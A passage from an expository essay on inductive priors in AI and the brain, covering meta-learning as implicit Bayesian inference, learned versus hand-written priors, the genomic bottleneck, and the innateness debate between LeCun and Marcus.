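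LeCun's position is more consistent than it sounds. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, accept that a system needs "strong assumptions about the world" to adapt quickly to new tasks. They want the system to acquire these assumptions through **self-supervised learning**, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data. The result would be a world model, which predicts what will happen next and lets the system plan for tasks it has never practised. Convolution is compatible with this approach because it is a much weaker assumption than a list of objects.

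Self-supervised learning also avoids Turing's limit on rewards. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which provides at most one bit of information. A network that predicts the missing parts of a picture can learn from every part it gets wrong. Both sides agree that a fast learner needs strong priors, but they disagree about whether people should write them.

Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* that prediction has not been enough. They think language models reason well about advanced subjects but fail at basic ones because they lack core knowledge. That was a reasonable explanation for many failures at the time, but it is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has scored almost perfectly on games built around core knowledge. However, such games don't test how well a machine can operate in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

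### Learning a prior from many tasks

A learner can also acquire a prior in the exact, Bayesian sense, usually through **meta-learning**. This means training a system on many tasks so that it acquires a learning method or a prior for new ones. The digits 010101 provide a simple example.

Suppose the training data contains 12,800 long sequences. Half of them alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and the other half come from flips of a fair coin. A network reads each sequence and predicts the probability of each next digit. It is trained to minimise average log loss, which is lowest when the probability it gives each digit equals that digit's actual frequency after the preceding digits.

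All 6,400 alternating sequences begin with 010101, and so do about 100 of the coin sequences, one in 64. The next digit is 0 in all of the alternating sequences and in about 50 of these coin sequences, so the best prediction gives 0 a probability of about 6,450/6,500, or 0.992. A Bayesian learner that gives alternation a prior probability of 1/2 arrives at the same figure. If the network learns the task well, it behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule to a list of hypotheses, with the mix of training sequences as its prior, even though it has no such list and never applies the rule.

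The network would learn a different prior from a different mix of training sequences. If the mix contained every possible sequence equally often, the network would never learn to do better than chance, so the no-free-lunch theorems still apply to meta-learning.

In practice, a network only approximates Bayes' rule, because its capacity and training are limited. Its behaviour on a sequence unlike any in the training data depends on the network's own inductive bias.

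Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to the Solomonoff prior in 2024. They generated random programs in a minimal programming language, ran them, and trained several kinds of network to predict the output. A network that did this perfectly would approximate Solomonoff's predictor, with the minimal language as its reference machine. Larger networks came closer, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. The researchers still chose the language, and they had to cut off programs that ran for too long.

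In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths gave a neural network a prior that people had already written. They started with a Bayesian model of language learning that can learn a simple artificial language from a few examples but is too slow for a real one. They drew many artificial languages from the model's prior and adjusted the network's starting settings until it could learn each new language quickly. The network then learned new artificial languages from few examples, much as the Bayesian model did, but it could also learn from millions of words of English. This method combines a designer's knowledge with a network's flexibility, since enough data can override the starting settings.

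### Can a machine find a better way to learn?

Meta-learning can in principle produce the learning method as well as the prior. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, argues that this should be difficult because automated search works well for programs that are complicated but quick to run. A program that recognises trucks has to capture a huge number of details about their shapes and colours, and a computer can test it thousands of times a second. A learning method instead rests on a few simple principles, which people can work out, and a single test can occupy a large computer for weeks. At a week per test, a thousand tests in a row would take about 19 years.

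The essay supported this by observing that people had designed every well-known learning method, apart from a few adjustable settings. That is no longer true. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported in *Nature* that it had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule automatically. Many agents learned to play many games while an outer program repeatedly adjusted their learning rule to increase the reward they earned. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on the standard Atari games and did better than several leading methods on other tasks that had not been used to discover it.

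This is strong evidence that a machine can improve on learning methods designed by people. But the researchers still chose the training games, wrote the outer program and decided what form the rule could take. Much of current practice still fits the essay's preferred comparison, in which the programmers' code corresponds to the human genome and training to a person's lifetime of learning.

### How much fits in a genome?

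The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds at most about six billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. Evolution must therefore have produced rules for growing a brain instead of a plan of every connection.

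The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the **genomic bottleneck**. He argues that animals still owe much of their behaviour to innate wiring, since many can do useful things soon after birth. He also argues that the bottleneck may have helped. Rules short enough to fit in a genome have to capture what is common to many lives rather than the details of one.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same limit. On this view, the genome supplies a general learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and people learn everything else. The best evidence is an experiment published in 2000, in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That area developed the typical features of a visual area, and the ferrets could see with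 it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by the echoes of clicks also use brain areas that normally handle vision.

These cases are good evidence that the same brain tissue can learn very different things. They don't show that it learns without priors, because sights and sounds both have local patterns that a single inductive bias could exploit. On the other side, Marcus cites evidence that the basic structure of the brain forms even in animals whose nerve cells can't send signals to each other, so that structure can't depend on experience.

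The size of the genome doesn't settle the dispute. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but one per cent of it is still 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, far more than a programmer would need to write simple rules about objects, faces and falling. Both sides agree that some machinery is innate, and they differ mainly over how much of it concerns particular subjects.

### Does a learned prior just move the assumption?

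A sceptic can object that learning a prior only moves the choice of prior to an earlier stage, because the learned prior depends on the training tasks and on the biases of the outer program that does the training. If another program selects those tasks and biases, its selections depend on its own training tasks and biases. For people, the outer process was evolution, and the tasks were finding food and avoiding death.

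Marcus rejects the common reply that evolution is just another kind of learning. He thinks this stretches "learning" to cover any change over time, so that even rock formations would count as products of it. In his view, evolution builds prior knowledge into an animal rather than removing the need for it. He is right about the animal, since a newborn foal that can walk has a prior wherever that prior came from. But the origin matters to a designer, because a process that produces priors may need much weaker assumptions than the priors it produces.

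The alternating digits show how large the difference can be. Suppose a learner meets 1,000 long sequences, half of them alternating and half from a fair coin. Three learners know that these are the only two kinds, but they start with different beliefs about how common each kind is:

| Learner | Total log loss, leaving out the coin tosses themselves |
|---|---|
| Always gives alternation a prior weight of 2^-20 | about 10,000 bits |
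| Knows from the start that half the sequences alternate | about 1,000 bits |
| Treats every possible share of alternating sequences as equally likely, and updates it after each sequence | about 1,005 bits |

The first learner needs 20 bits for every alternating sequence because it starts each one with the same low prior for alternation. The third learner starts without the share but learns from earlier sequences, and it needs only about five bits more than the learner given the share at the start. Moving the assumption up a level made it almost harmless because the 1,000 tasks provided evidence about it. Spreading weight over many reference machines works similarly.

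However, the third learner still assumes that there are only two kinds of sequence. If the next one goes 0, 0, 1, 1, the learner has no hypothesis that fits, and seeing more alternating sequences won't give it one. Training on many tasks can correct assumptions that those tasks provide evidence about, but not an assumption that they all share. In a large network, people may not know what the shared assumptions are, whereas a designer can read a prior that somebody wrote down.

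The outer process also needs failures to learn from. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on the side of a cliff, which is better off with a few useful priors than with a flexible brain that needs several falls to learn. It has those priors because many earlier ibexes fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* gives the time and danger involved in learning as a reason to expect some innate knowledge in people. Such knowledge is most plausible where some feature of the world has stayed constant and survival depends on it.

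The same reasoning suggests that designers should supply priors when a system can't safely learn from failure. When tasks are plentiful and failures do little harm, as in Go, a learned prior will usually rest on weaker assumptions than a hand-written one and be easier to correct. But a robot in a world with traps, where a single failure is permanent, can't learn caution from its own mistakes. It could practise in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but then the designer has to put the cliffs and the gravity into the simulator.
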